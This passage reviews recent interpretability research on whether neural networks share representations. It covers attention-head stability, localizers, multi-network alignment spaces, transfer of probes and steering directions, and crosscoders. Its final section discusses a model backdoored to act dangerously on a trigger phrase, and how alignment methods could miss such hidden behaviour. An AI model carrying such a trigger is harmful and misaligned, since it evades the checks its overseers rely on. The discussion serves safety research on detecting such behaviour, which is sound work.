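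The paper concludes that models are converging on which items are neighbors, but not on how far apart the items are. It calls this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and presents it as a refinement of the original hypothesis. The team found the same pattern when they compared language models with video models.

Correcting for chance does not show how detailed the agreement is. A set of 1,024 pictures may include only a few dogs, so two models can agree on which pictures are closest to a dog photo just by recognizing dogs. Among a million pictures, they would have to agree on which of thousands of dogs look most alike. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) expanded the test set from 1,024 items to a million and found that the link between language ability and agreement with DINOv2, a vision model, weakened. The overlap was still about 800 times the chance level with 15 million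 items, but the paper argues that this ratio is irrelevant. Models may therefore agree on broad groupings but not on details, much as Mehrer and colleagues' copies agreed on categories but not on their members.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise reports that performance and similarity are linked only under the nearest-neighbor measure. It adds that researchers have not agreed on what the networks are supposed to be converging toward. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) rejects the Platonic hypothesis partly because it finds this endpoint unclear, and defends the weaker claim that models' representations align.

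Even perfect agreement in similarities would not prove that two networks represent the same thing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that such measures cannot show whether a network represents one property or another that usually accompanies it. Dujmović and colleagues make the same objection to RSA. The paper suggests studying how networks use their representations in tasks.

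## Can the same component be found again in each network?

A researcher who has found an attention head with a clear function in one network may want to know whether other networks have such a head, and where. An atlas of network components would predict the head's location from its location in networks already studied. A localizer would find the head by running a standard test on each network. An atlas would save more work, but it can work only if components are in roughly the same place across networks.

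### Five kinds of correspondence

Trott lists five ways in which components of different networks can correspond:

- Function: the components do the same job, wherever they are.
- Development: they form at a similar point in training, such as after 2 billion tokens.
- Position: they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth, such as halfway through the network.
- Relations: they interact with other components in the same way. For example, a head may always come one layer after the head that supplies its input.
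- Configuration: they occupy a similar region of weight space, the space of all possible settings of the weights.

The idea comes from neurophysiology, where researchers classify cells by their genes, firing patterns and connections, even though circuits vary from animal to animal. Trott still requires, at minimum, that two circuits have the same function, but he argues that a match in other respects makes it more plausible that they are the same circuit.

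His most promising candidate is the induction head, which helps a model continue a repeated sequence. If a text has already mentioned Marie Curie and the word "Marie" appears again, an induction head attends to "Curie", the word that followed last time. The induction head depends on another head that attends to the previous token. Earlier studies found induction heads in models of various sizes, at similar relative depths and with similar timing in training. These heads therefore correspond in every way on the list except possibly configuration, which those studies did not settle.

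### Same time, different place

Trott tested timing and position on the simpler previous-token heads. He ran the nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes on ten English stories at 16 checkpoints. Let $a_t$ be the share of a head's attention that goes from token $t$ to the token just before it. In a sentence of $n$ tokens, the head's score is the average

$$\frac{a_2 + a_3 + \dots + a_n}{n-1}$$

A head that always attends entirely to the preceding token scores 1. Trott then tracked the highest score in each network over training.

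Strong previous-token attention appeared at nearly the same time across the networks, after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the networks explained 95% of the variation. The average correlation between two networks' trajectories was 0.99 for networks of the same size and 0.95 for networks of different sizes. In larger networks, the heads formed slightly earlier, developed faster and reached higher scores.

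Correlations this high are easier to get than they might seem, because every trajectory starts low and ends high, and correlation does not measure differences in height. Pythia also has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so heads that form at different times in that interval appear to form together. Still, the heads did not form tens of thousands of steps apart, as they could have.

Position was much less consistent. In Pythia-14M, the heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. An atlas could narrow the search to eight of the model's 24 heads, but no further. Across the four sizes, Trott saw only some tendency for the heads to be in the middle layers. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, the layer of the heads for ambiguous words also varied between seeds.

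Trott identified the heads by where they attend and did not test their effect on the output. He therefore showed that similar attention patterns appear at similar times, but not that the heads have the same function.

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) studied every head in a network instead of one kind. The researchers trained small GPT-style models of 26 designs, with 50 copies of most designs and five copies of the largest. For each head in one copy, they searched the same layer of another copy for the head with the most similar attention on 100 prompts. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again toward the last layer.

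When the team allowed matches from any layer, most heads still matched best with a head at the same depth, though matches were more scattered in the middle layers. An atlas could therefore use depth as a coordinate, at least among copies of one design. But in deeper layers, the unstable heads tended to matter more to the network than the stable heads beside them, so the atlas would be least reliable for some of the most important heads. Training with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, made heads substantially more alike across copies.

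The similarity scores need a baseline because these models can only attend backward. A head that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends to the first token do different jobs, but both attend to the first token when processing either of the first two tokens. On a prompt of $n$ tokens, their similarity under Bali and colleagues' measure is $2/n$, or 0.4 for five tokens and 0.04 for 50. This may partly explain why the team found much lower similarity with longer prompts.

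### Heads that change jobs

Components can move even within one network during training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In one of its four tasks, the model reads a sentence such as "After Ann and Tom sat down, Ann handed the menu to" and should continue with "Tom". At each checkpoint, an algorithm estimated how much each connection mattered, then searched for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

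The main kinds of attention head formed at similar points in training in models of different sizes. Most models had induction heads soon after 2 billion training tokens. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens.

Individual heads did not always keep their roles. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main head for continuing series such as "Thursday, Friday" lost that role, and a head in layer 11 became the main one instead. The model's performance remained stable throughout. An atlas entry could therefore become wrong if the developer kept training the network it describes.

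The algorithm for the name task was more stable than the particular heads that carried it out. In the fully trained Pythia-160M, some heads detect the repeated name, others use this information to direct attention away from it, and name movers copy the remaining name. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect at each step passed through the expected kind of head. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, both across checkpoints and in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The heads' functions and relations to each other were more consistent than their positions, although the larger models also used a kind of head that Pythia-160M's circuit lacked.

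All these models come from one family and learned from the same text, and the tasks were easy enough for small models to do. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms. *Position* cites studies of other settings in which even the high-level mechanism varied between models, along with their behavior in unusual cases.

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) looked for induction heads beyond Pythia, in models with up to 7 billion parameters and different designs and training data. The method screens every head for the induction attention pattern, then switches off the heads that pass and compares the drop in performance with the drop from switching off random heads in the same layers. Xu found a small induction circuit, usually of three to six heads, in every model tested. However, three of the largest models scored only 1.0–4.8% on the test sequences before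 any heads were removed, so removing heads could not lower their scores much.

Xu also trained a 51-million-parameter model from six seeds to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text. All six learned the task, but each used different heads. In one seed, switching off four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while switching off four others in that layer had no effect. An atlas made from that seed would have identified the wrong heads in the other five, but the same test worked in all of them.

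### A language localizer for language models

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) adapted the brain localizer for language to 18 language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of nonwords from neuroscience experiments, and recorded the response of every unit at the output of every layer. LLaMA-3-8B, for example, has 131,072 of these units. For each unit, they calculated a t-statistic, the difference between its average responses to sentences and nonwords divided by the uncertainty in that difference. The 1% of units with the highest t-statistics became the model's "language network".

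The team then switched off these units in ten of the models and, for comparison, switched off the same number of random units. The table shows the average score on three language benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | Intact | Without language units | Without random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 69.2 | 49.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT2-XL | 71.0 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 74.8 | 41.5 | 72.7 |
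| Phi-3.5-Mini | 77.7 | 41.0 | 76.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 72.4 | 40.4 | 70.9 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 75.8 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 77.1 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.0 | 45.1 | 74.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 69.6 | 42.1 | 69.1 |

Removing the language units lowered every model's score by at least 13 points, while removing random units lowered it by less than 3 in all but one model. Mistral-7B normally completes the familiar sentence when given "The quick brown fox", but without its language units it produced "fool" over and over.

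The models differed in how concentrated these units were. Switching off the top 0.125% lowered Gemma-2B's score by 24 points but LLaMA-3.1-8B's by less than 2. On new stimuli, the selected units responded more to sentences than to equations or computer code, as human language regions do.

This is good evidence that the localizer finds important units, but not that those units are specific to language. They might be necessary for processing any ordinary text. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without them cannot understand its input, so it fails any task given in words. People with damage confined to their language regions, by contrast, can often still do arithmetic.

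Results also depend on how researchers switch units off. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that setting a unit to zero can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Performance may then fall even if the unit has no special role in the task. Zeroing random units is a fair comparison only if it is equally abnormal, and it may be less so if the selected units are usually more active. Replacing a unit's activity with its activity on another input avoids most of this problem.

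### When there may be nothing to find

Every network has a top 1% of units, whether or not it has a distinct component for the task. AlKhamissi and colleagues ran into this problem with two other brain localizers. One contrasts hard and easy arithmetic to find units for demanding tasks. The other contrasts stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs to find units for theory of mind (the ability to reason about what other people believe).

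The results varied between models. In Phi-3.5-Mini, switching off the arithmetic units lowered the score on a mathematics test from 40.3% to 32.1%, while switching off random units caused no such drop. In Qwen2.5-3B, switching off either the arithmetic units or random units lowered the score by almost the same amount. Switching off Qwen2.5-3B's supposed theory-of-mind units lowered its score on a theory-of-mind test from 70.6% to 66.8%, but switching off random units lowered it to 53.5%.

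The theory-of-mind localizer has only ten stories of each kind, so chance differences can easily look meaningful. If no unit in a network truly distinguished the two kinds of story, and the errors followed a bell curve, about 1% of units would still have a t-statistic above 2.5, which would count as significant for a unit tested alone. In a model with 131,072 units, the localizer would return 1,310 of them.

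A larger study with two of the same researchers, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), strengthened these doubts. It covered 11 language models and five that also process images. Switching off the selected units did not hurt performance significantly more than switching off random units on any of six benchmarks. On one mathematics benchmark, switching off the units that responded least to the task did significantly more damage. The arithmetic units also mattered more for theory-of-mind tests than the theory-of-mind units did. The models may lack distinct components for these abilities, but Jamaa and colleagues also suggest that the stimuli were too narrow to find them.

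Localizers have done better with grammar. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared seven models' responses to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences across 67 grammatical phenomena. They selected units twice for each phenomenon, using separate sets of sentences, and the two selections shared 63–95% of their units. When they labeled sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical at random, the overlap was 1.03%, about what would be expected by chance when each selection contains 1% of a model's units.

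Units that were selected reliably did not always have much effect on accuracy. Switching them off reduced accuracy on new sentences by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units, but the average drop ranged from 20.9 points in Gemma-3-4B to 0.8 in DeepSeek-7B. Drops were not significantly larger for phenomena whose units were selected more consistently.

A localizer that returns units in every network can't show how common a component is, just as brain maps that include every region by design can't, so researchers need a test that can come out negative. Xu also measures each head's attention to randomly chosen positions, which shows how high a score can be when there is no real pattern. The result would be negative if no head in a network scored above that level, or if removing the heads that did was no more harmful than removing random heads.

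### Selecting units by their effects

A unit can respond to a task without contributing to the answer, so some researchers select units by their estimated effect on the output. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Let $a_i$ and $a'_i$ be the activation of neuron $i$ on the original and altered problem, and let $m$ be the model's preference for the original answer over the altered one. The neuron's score is

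$$s_i = (a'_i - a_i)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

This score estimates how much the preference would change if the neuron had the activation it has on the altered problem. If its activation would fall from 3 to 1, and each unit of activation adds 0.3 to the preference, the score is −0.6.

Han and colleagues selected the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effects on each task. The tasks belonged to four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The overlap between two tasks' neurons averaged 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. When the team replaced the activity of one task's neurons with their activity on altered problems, accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

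Language neurons affected tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%, whereas the models in AlKhamissi and colleagues' study could not do any task in words without their language units. The methods probably explain much of the difference. Comparing sentences with nonwords can pick out anything a model needs to read text, while comparing sentences that differ in one grammatical detail picks out neurons for that detail.

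Han and colleagues also compared the six models without matching their neurons. Each model has a table of the neuron overlap between tasks, and they correlated these tables across models, much as RSA correlates tables of distances. The average rank correlation was 0.70, so tasks that overlap more in one model tend to overlap more in the others, even though the models differ in size and design. This is evidence that the models are organized similarly, but it doesn't identify a neuron in one model with a neuron in another.

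Tasks in one domain also use similar words, which could produce some of the overlap. As a check, the team analyzed GPT-2, which cannot do the reasoning tasks. It separated language from the other domains but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. The control is imperfect because GPT-2 probably also represents word meanings less well than the larger models do.

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. Circuits for different grammatical and word-level tasks overlapped little, so the team found no single language network of shared parts. But when they kept one such circuit intact and disrupted the rest of the model, the circuit did better on other grammatical and word-level tasks than on tasks that required reasoning or knowledge. Researchers can therefore reach different conclusions about the same models depending on whether they compare the circuits'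 parts or what the circuits can do.

### Would automated search make generalization unnecessary?

If software can find the circuits in any new model, researchers may not need to predict them from other models. Trott replies that they would still need a shared vocabulary, and that a theory of what makes models similar or different would itself be a measure of progress in the field.

Automated search also shares the main weakness of localizers, because it can return a circuit when no real mechanism exists. Tigges and colleagues note that the circuits their algorithm found at early checkpoints, before the models could do the tasks, were generally not meaningful. They recognized this from the models' poor performance, but performance isn't always a reliable check, because a model can do a task well using a mechanism that a particular search method represents badly. The search also takes a lot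 of compute, so the team left out Pythia's two largest models.

Search tools also depend on choices that researchers tested on other models. Xu set the threshold for counting a head as part of an induction circuit on Pythia-410M, then applied it to three larger models. In a later check, the heads that met the threshold captured 94–100% of the effect in each larger model, but they included only three of the circuit's six heads in Pythia-1B.

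## What happens when many networks are aligned into one space?

A localizer can only find a component that a researcher already knows how to test for. Researchers can instead align the networks' whole patterns of activity, as hyperalignment does with brains. In 2026, several teams tried this on sets of 4 to about 20 networks. Each team gave all its networks the same inputs and used the template loop from hyperalignment, which statisticians call generalized Procrustes analysis. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) treats aligning networks and aligning people's fMRI data as two uses of the same principle, that shared inputs reveal a common geometry behind different coordinates.

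Aligning networks takes an extra step because their layers have different widths. Some teams pad the narrower networks with zeros, which loses no information. Others compress every network to the same number of dimensions, which discards the directions in which each network's responses vary least.

### One rotation per network

Matching networks in pairs becomes impractical as their number grows. Twenty networks form 190 pairs, each with its own rotation, and the rotations can contradict one another. Translating activity from network A to network B may give a different result if it goes through network C. Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-way Representation Alignment*, fitted one rotation per network instead, so 20 networks need only 20. If $R_A$ takes network A's activity into the shared space, $R_A R_B^{\top}$ takes it on to network B. Going through C gives

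$$(R_A R_C^{\top})(R_C R_B^{\top}) = R_A R_B^{\top}$$

because $R_C^{\top}R_C$ cancels out. The route therefore never matters. This doesn't make the translation accurate, since a bad rotation gives the same wrong answer by every route.

The shared space can also improve translation between two poorly matched networks. Achara and colleagues trained two image classifiers after replacing 85% of their training images with black-and-white outlines. They trained a simple classifier on one network's activity and tested it on activity translated from the other. A direct rotation between the two worked badly. When the team translated through the shared space instead, accuracy rose steadily as they added networks trained on normal photographs, probably because each outline-trained network was easier to match to a good template than to the other.

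The template needs some good networks to begin with. In a test with only two networks and nothing but outlines, accuracy fell to about 4% on a 100-class task.

Adding a new network to an existing space takes little computation. Starting from a space built with ten image networks, the team added ten more, one at a time, fitting only the new network's rotation. Accuracy averaged 0.2 percentage points lower than when they recomputed the whole space. A laboratory could keep a reference space and add each new model as it appears, much as brain researchers add new people to a standard template.

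### Keeping distances or maximizing agreement

Achara and colleagues also tested ten language models, each trained on a different language, with translated transcripts of TED talks. Given a sentence in one language, the method had to find its translation in another by comparing the two models' activity:

| Method | Correct sentence ranked first, average | Worst pair of languages |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rotation for each pair | 43.0% | 23.0% |
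| Shared space, rotations only | 43.3% | 23.6% |
| Shared space, stretching allowed | 48.7% | 28.8% |
| Shared space, rotations plus correction | 50.3% | 31.4% |

The first two rows are almost the same, so the main benefits of a shared space here are consistency and convenience. The third method extends canonical correlation analysis to many networks. It stretches and drops dimensions to match the networks as closely as possible, which distorts the distances within each one.

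In the fourth method, Achara and colleagues start from the rotations and then train a small network that all the models share. This network moves each model's response to a sentence toward the average direction of all the models' responses, with a penalty for moving it too far. The correction also made it easier to group short user requests by what the user wanted. A standard score for how well the clusters matched the true categories rose from 0.198 to 0.300, while rotations alone left it unchanged.

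This improvement calls for caution in interpretability because the correction pulls every model toward the consensus, so a cluster that appears only afterward may come from the other models. The correction also reduced the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the shared space, from 518 to 321 in the translation test. When the models had little in common, the correction made the results worse, and Achara and colleagues recommend plain rotations in such cases.

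### Which inputs do networks agree on?

CKA and RSA usually summarize a whole set of inputs in one number. Once the networks are in a shared space, researchers can score each input separately. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, let $y_{pj}$ be the response of network $p$ to input $j$ in the shared space. With $N$ networks, the agreement on that input is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

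$$S_j = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{p \neq q}\cos(y_{pj},\, y_{qj})$$

Once the team has fixed the rotations, the score for one photograph no longer depends on which other photographs are in the test, whereas in RSA a photograph's row of distances changes whenever the set does. But the score is an average over pairs of networks, so it doesn't show which networks differ. With three networks, the score is one third if two respond identically and the other responds at right angles to them, and also if all three differ equally, with a cosine of one third between every pair.

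Saha and colleagues first checked that the shared space works. For each item's response in one network, they found the nearest response in another network and counted how often both were responses to the same item. With 21 image classifiers and 5,000 new photographs, each network's average match rate was between 64% and 87%, compared with 0.02% by chance. With 12 language models and 300 new sentences, it was between 55% and 97%, compared with 0.33% by chance.

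Despite these high figures, the correlation between matched dimensions averaged only about 0.35 to 0.58. Retrieval can succeed even when much of the response differs, because the right photograph only has to be closer than the other 4,999.

The networks agreed most on clear, typical photographs and least on cluttered or unusual ones. Images that caused disagreement among convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, also tended to cause disagreement among transformers. The same overlap appeared between networks trained with and without category labels, and between large and small networks. Language models showed a similar but weaker pattern, agreeing on plain sentences about everyday scenes and disagreeing on technical statements and fragments.

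The agreement scores of untrained image networks were almost unrelated to those of trained ones, so the pattern depends on what networks learn and not just on the pictures or the architecture. For language models, the two sets of scores had a weak positive relation.

The team used the same loop on fMRI data from four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Early visual areas agreed on much the same photographs across people, and so did higher visual areas, but the two sets of photographs overlapped little. The scores from both groups of areas had little relation to the networks' scores. Scanner noise could explain some of this, but probably not all of it, because the early areas were fairly consistent across people. Disagreement between networks about a photograph therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people's brains will disagree about it too.

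Agreement among networks of one kind predicts their agreement with networks of another kind. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, aligned four large vision models using 1,024 captioned photographs from Wikipedia, then compared them with language models given the captions. The similarity was up to twice as high for photographs on which the vision models agreed as for those on which they didn't. A single score for the similarity of vision and language models thus depends heavily on how many photographs of the first kind the test contains.

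### Five small language models

A shared space can include networks other than transformers. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) aligned four small transformers from different developers with Mamba, which has no attention heads and instead compresses the preceding text into a running summary of fixed size. They wrote 400 short texts in two sets of 200. For the main test, they used 160 from each set, leaving out computer code and languages other than English, which all the models treated as very different from everything else.

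Searches in the shared space, using the models' final layers, ranked the right text first 91% of the time in one set and 93% in the other. Each search covered only 32 texts, so chance was 3%, and the task was much easier than picking one photograph out of 5,000. Separate linear maps between each pair of models did worse, at 82% and 85%. Accuracy in the shared space was lowest between Mamba and the transformer Qwen, at just under 80% in the first set.

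The order reversed in the middle layers, where the shared space found the right text 26–40% of the time and the separate linear maps found it 56–67% of the time. Gabriel and colleagues therefore built their space from the final layer alone. They conclude that a rotation helps only where the models have already converged. This restriction is a serious drawback for circuit research, because the final layer prepares the model's output and most of the computation happens before it.

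The space also worked poorly on some kinds of text unlike anything used to build it. Accuracy was 90% on commands and lists but only 30% on mathematical expressions, where chance was 10%. Accuracy was high on ordinary sentences full of numbers, so the symbols were probably the problem. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only ten texts of each kind. Adding code and foreign-language texts to the alignment raised accuracy on new texts of those kinds from 45% to 84%, but lowered it by 2 points on the original categories.

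One early result was confounded by question type. A question's position in the shared space seemed to predict whether Pythia, one of the five models, would answer it correctly. But Pythia got all 24 arithmetic questions wrong and 21 of 24 factual questions right, so distinguishing arithmetic from factual questions was enough to predict most of its results. Among factual questions alone, the team found no reliable signal, though there were too few wrong answers to rule one out.

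### Does a finding carry over with the activity?

Matching activity across networks is most useful for interpretability if a discovery made in one network also holds in another. Researchers have mainly tested this with two kinds of direction in a network's activity. A probe detects a property, such as whether a review is positive, by measuring how far the activity points along one direction. A steering direction changes the network's behavior when researchers add it to the activity. Most of these tests use a map between two networks, but a shared space provides such a map for every pair of networks aligned to it.

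Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, ran the broadest test, with 11 language models from five families and all 110 ordered pairs of them. They fitted each linear map on unlabeled prompts, then used it to carry over a direction that they had found with labeled data in the first model. One direction scores possible answers by how likely they are to be correct. Let $E_0$ be the second model's accuracy without any such direction, $E_{\text{own}}$ its accuracy with a direction found in that model, and $E_{\text{carried}}$ its accuracy with the imported one. The share recovered is

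$$\frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{own}} - E_0}$$

For example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 34% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 78% with its own direction. An imported direction that reached 56% would have recovered half of the gain. The team repeated this with ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and also carried over a probe for positive and negative reviews:

| Prompts used to fit the map | TruthfulQA gain recovered | ARC gain recovered | Accuracy on reviews |
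|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems only | 15% | −66% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions | 77% | 16% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and similar tasks | 82% | 73% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary questions and the task itself | 98% | 88% | 89.6% |

The best imported probes matched the models' own review probes, which averaged 89.5%. Results were similar for a steering direction for refusing requests. It had 54% of the effect of a model's own direction when imported with the map built from ordinary questions, and adding relevant prompts raised this to 102%. Random directions had almost no effect.

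These averages include only models whose own direction worked, which excluded two of the 11 models on ARC. The study therefore shows that a direction can carry over when the second model has a usable counterpart, but not how often it has one.

### Directions that the prompts don't cover

The ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC, but the map fitted on them recovered little of the ARC gain. The correctness direction depends on how a model represents a question followed by a possible answer, and these prompts contained only the questions. Armstrong and colleagues used this observation to develop a measure of coverage.

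Choose axes along which the first model's responses to the prompts vary independently. Let $v_i$ be the amount of variation along axis $i$, $\delta_i$ the component of the direction along that axis, and $\lambda$ the map's penalty on large weights. The penalty shrinks each component to a fraction $v_i/(v_i+\lambda)$ of its size. Coverage is the length of what remains divided by the original length:

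$$c = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{v_i}{v_i+\lambda}\,\delta_i\right)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}}$$

Suppose a direction has components of 3 and 4. If the prompts produce plenty of variation along the first axis but none along the second, the map keeps the 3 and loses the 4. Coverage is then 3/5, or 0.6. The team proved that if two models are linearly related on the data a map covers, the imported direction differs from the second model's own direction only because of the part the map doesn't cover. In more than 16,000 runs, recovery rose and fell with coverage. Researchers can calculate coverage without any labels, so they can use it to spot likely problems before they trust an imported direction.

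### Reading a property and changing it

Probes seem to carry over more reliably than steering directions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested both between three models, for truthfulness and for positive or negative sentiment. The two uses need different maps. A steering direction is a change in activity, so the map from model A to model B can carry it directly. A probe $w$ turns activity into a score, $w^{\top}h_A$. If $M$ maps B's activity to A's, then

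$$w^{\top}h_A \approx w^{\top}M h_B = (M^{\top}w)^{\top}h_B$$

so the probe to use in B is $M^{\top}w$. If the map is a rotation, the two methods give the same direction.

Imported probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probes, and imported steering directions had 44–93% of the effect of the second model's own directions. The steering figure was lower than the probe figure in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the team's preset criteria. The maps fitted neutral text much better than the texts about truth and sentiment, so poor coverage of those texts may explain some of the loss.

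Within a single model, the best direction for detecting a property wasn't the best one for changing it. A probe that works in two models is therefore weak evidence that they use the property in the same way.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) reports that a rotation can transfer steering directions between language models almost as well as a more flexible map. For each of thousands of words, Murphy and Brostow found the direction in a layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted one rotation on 6,000 words, then tested it on 300 others in 56 ordered pairs of models from different families.

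Steering toward "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor". Murphy and Brostow compared the rotated direction's side effects with those of the second model's own direction. The correlation was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in the late ones, about 92% of what the best linear map achieved. Unlike in Gabriel and colleagues' study, the rotation worked in the middle layers, perhaps because Murphy and Brostow aligned directions by their effect on the output instead of aligning raw activity.

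Directions transferred between language models and image classifiers that had never seen text always shifted the output the right way on average, but their effect was only 20–23% as large as that of the receiving model's own directions.

### Successes that need a comparison

More complicated tools, such as SAEs, can also be transferred between related models. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved whole SAEs from small models to larger ones in the same family. The transferred SAEs were worse than ones trained on the larger model, but using them as a starting point for further training saved 30–50% of the computation. Steering directions for the language of a reply, transferred between two sizes of Gemma 2, worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation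 Transferability Hypothesis*, also transferred steering directions from small models to large ones, and concluded that small models can help guide the behavior of larger ones.

A direction taken from one model can appear to work in another because pushing a model in any direction changes its behavior. Armstrong and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Syed that transferred a direction for misaligned behavior across four model families. The direction changed the models' behavior, but random directions changed it about as much.

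A high success rate can also be misleading. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports Agarwal's results for 20 ordered pairs of models. Imported directions succeeded 71.0% of the time and the models' own directions 68.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The baseline was already 65.7%, so neither figure shows that steering had a large effect.

### Sharing features instead of axes

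A rotation between two networks of equal width gives every direction in one a counterpart in the other, whether or not the second network represents the same thing. Crosscoders avoid this. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that researchers train on several networks at once. It describes each input $x$ with a single list of feature activations, $f(x)$, and has a separate decoder $D_m$ for each network $m$. Leaving out a constant, it reconstructs the network's activity as

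$$h_m(x) \approx D_m f(x)$$

Each column of $D_m$ is one feature's direction in network $m$. If a feature's column is long in network A and close to zero in network B, the crosscoder assigns the feature to A alone. A researcher can therefore use the same crosscoder to list both shared and private features.

A universal SAE also uses one list of features for several networks, but it computes the list from one network's activity and then has to reconstruct the others' activity from it. This suits shared features but is a poor way to find private ones, because one network's activity generally can't reveal a feature that only another network has.

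Both tools share the instability of ordinary SAEs, so a feature that seems private to one network may be an accident of the crosscoder's training. A limited dictionary should also favor shared features, since each helps reconstruct several networks instead of just one. Before calling a feature private, a researcher should check that it reappears with other seeds and that changing it affects only the network it supposedly belongs to.

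Rotations, crosscoders and universal SAEs all require every network to receive the same inputs. Achara and colleagues point to methods that don't, including one by Jha and colleagues (2025) for text embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to summarize whole texts. Such methods have to rely on similarities in the overall structure of the data, as Marcos-Manchón and colleagues did when they aligned brains without shared photographs. Aligning without shared inputs matters less for networks than for people, because a researcher can usually give two networks the same text. It could help when only stored activity is available, or when the networks take different kinds of input.

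### What only one network has

Safety researchers often want to know what is unusual about a particular model. Suppose a developer has accidentally trained a model to behave dangerously whenever a certain phrase appears. If the phrase isn't among the inputs used for alignment, the shared space contains no information about the model's response to it, and the model may look entirely normal. Armstrong and colleagues found that leaving the answers off some science questions was enough to lose most of a useful direction, which suggests that smaller omissions can also hide important information.

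Even with the right input included, averaging 20 networks into a template shrinks a response that only one of them has to a twentieth of its size. Rotation doesn't remove the response from that network's own aligned data, but a researcher who studies only the template will probably miss it. Compressing the networks before aligning them may remove it altogether. An SAE carried over from a small model to a larger one can also miss features. Chen and colleagues point out that it can detect features only in a subspace of the larger model's space with no more dimensions than the small model has.

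One way to look for a network's peculiarities is to study what the shared space fails to explain. Hosseini and colleagues measured how far each network's response to each photograph was from the template. A large distance could mean that the network processes the photograph unusually, or that the photograph is hard for every network. When the team built the template from three of their vision models, the fourth model's response tended to be further from the template for photographs on which the first three differed more, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.43.

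A researcher should therefore look for inputs on which one network is far from the template while the others are close to it. If one network's distance is 0.9 and the others average 0.8, the input is probably just difficult. If the others average only 0.2, that network should be examined more closely. The comparison can still miss a dangerous response if none of the inputs triggers it.
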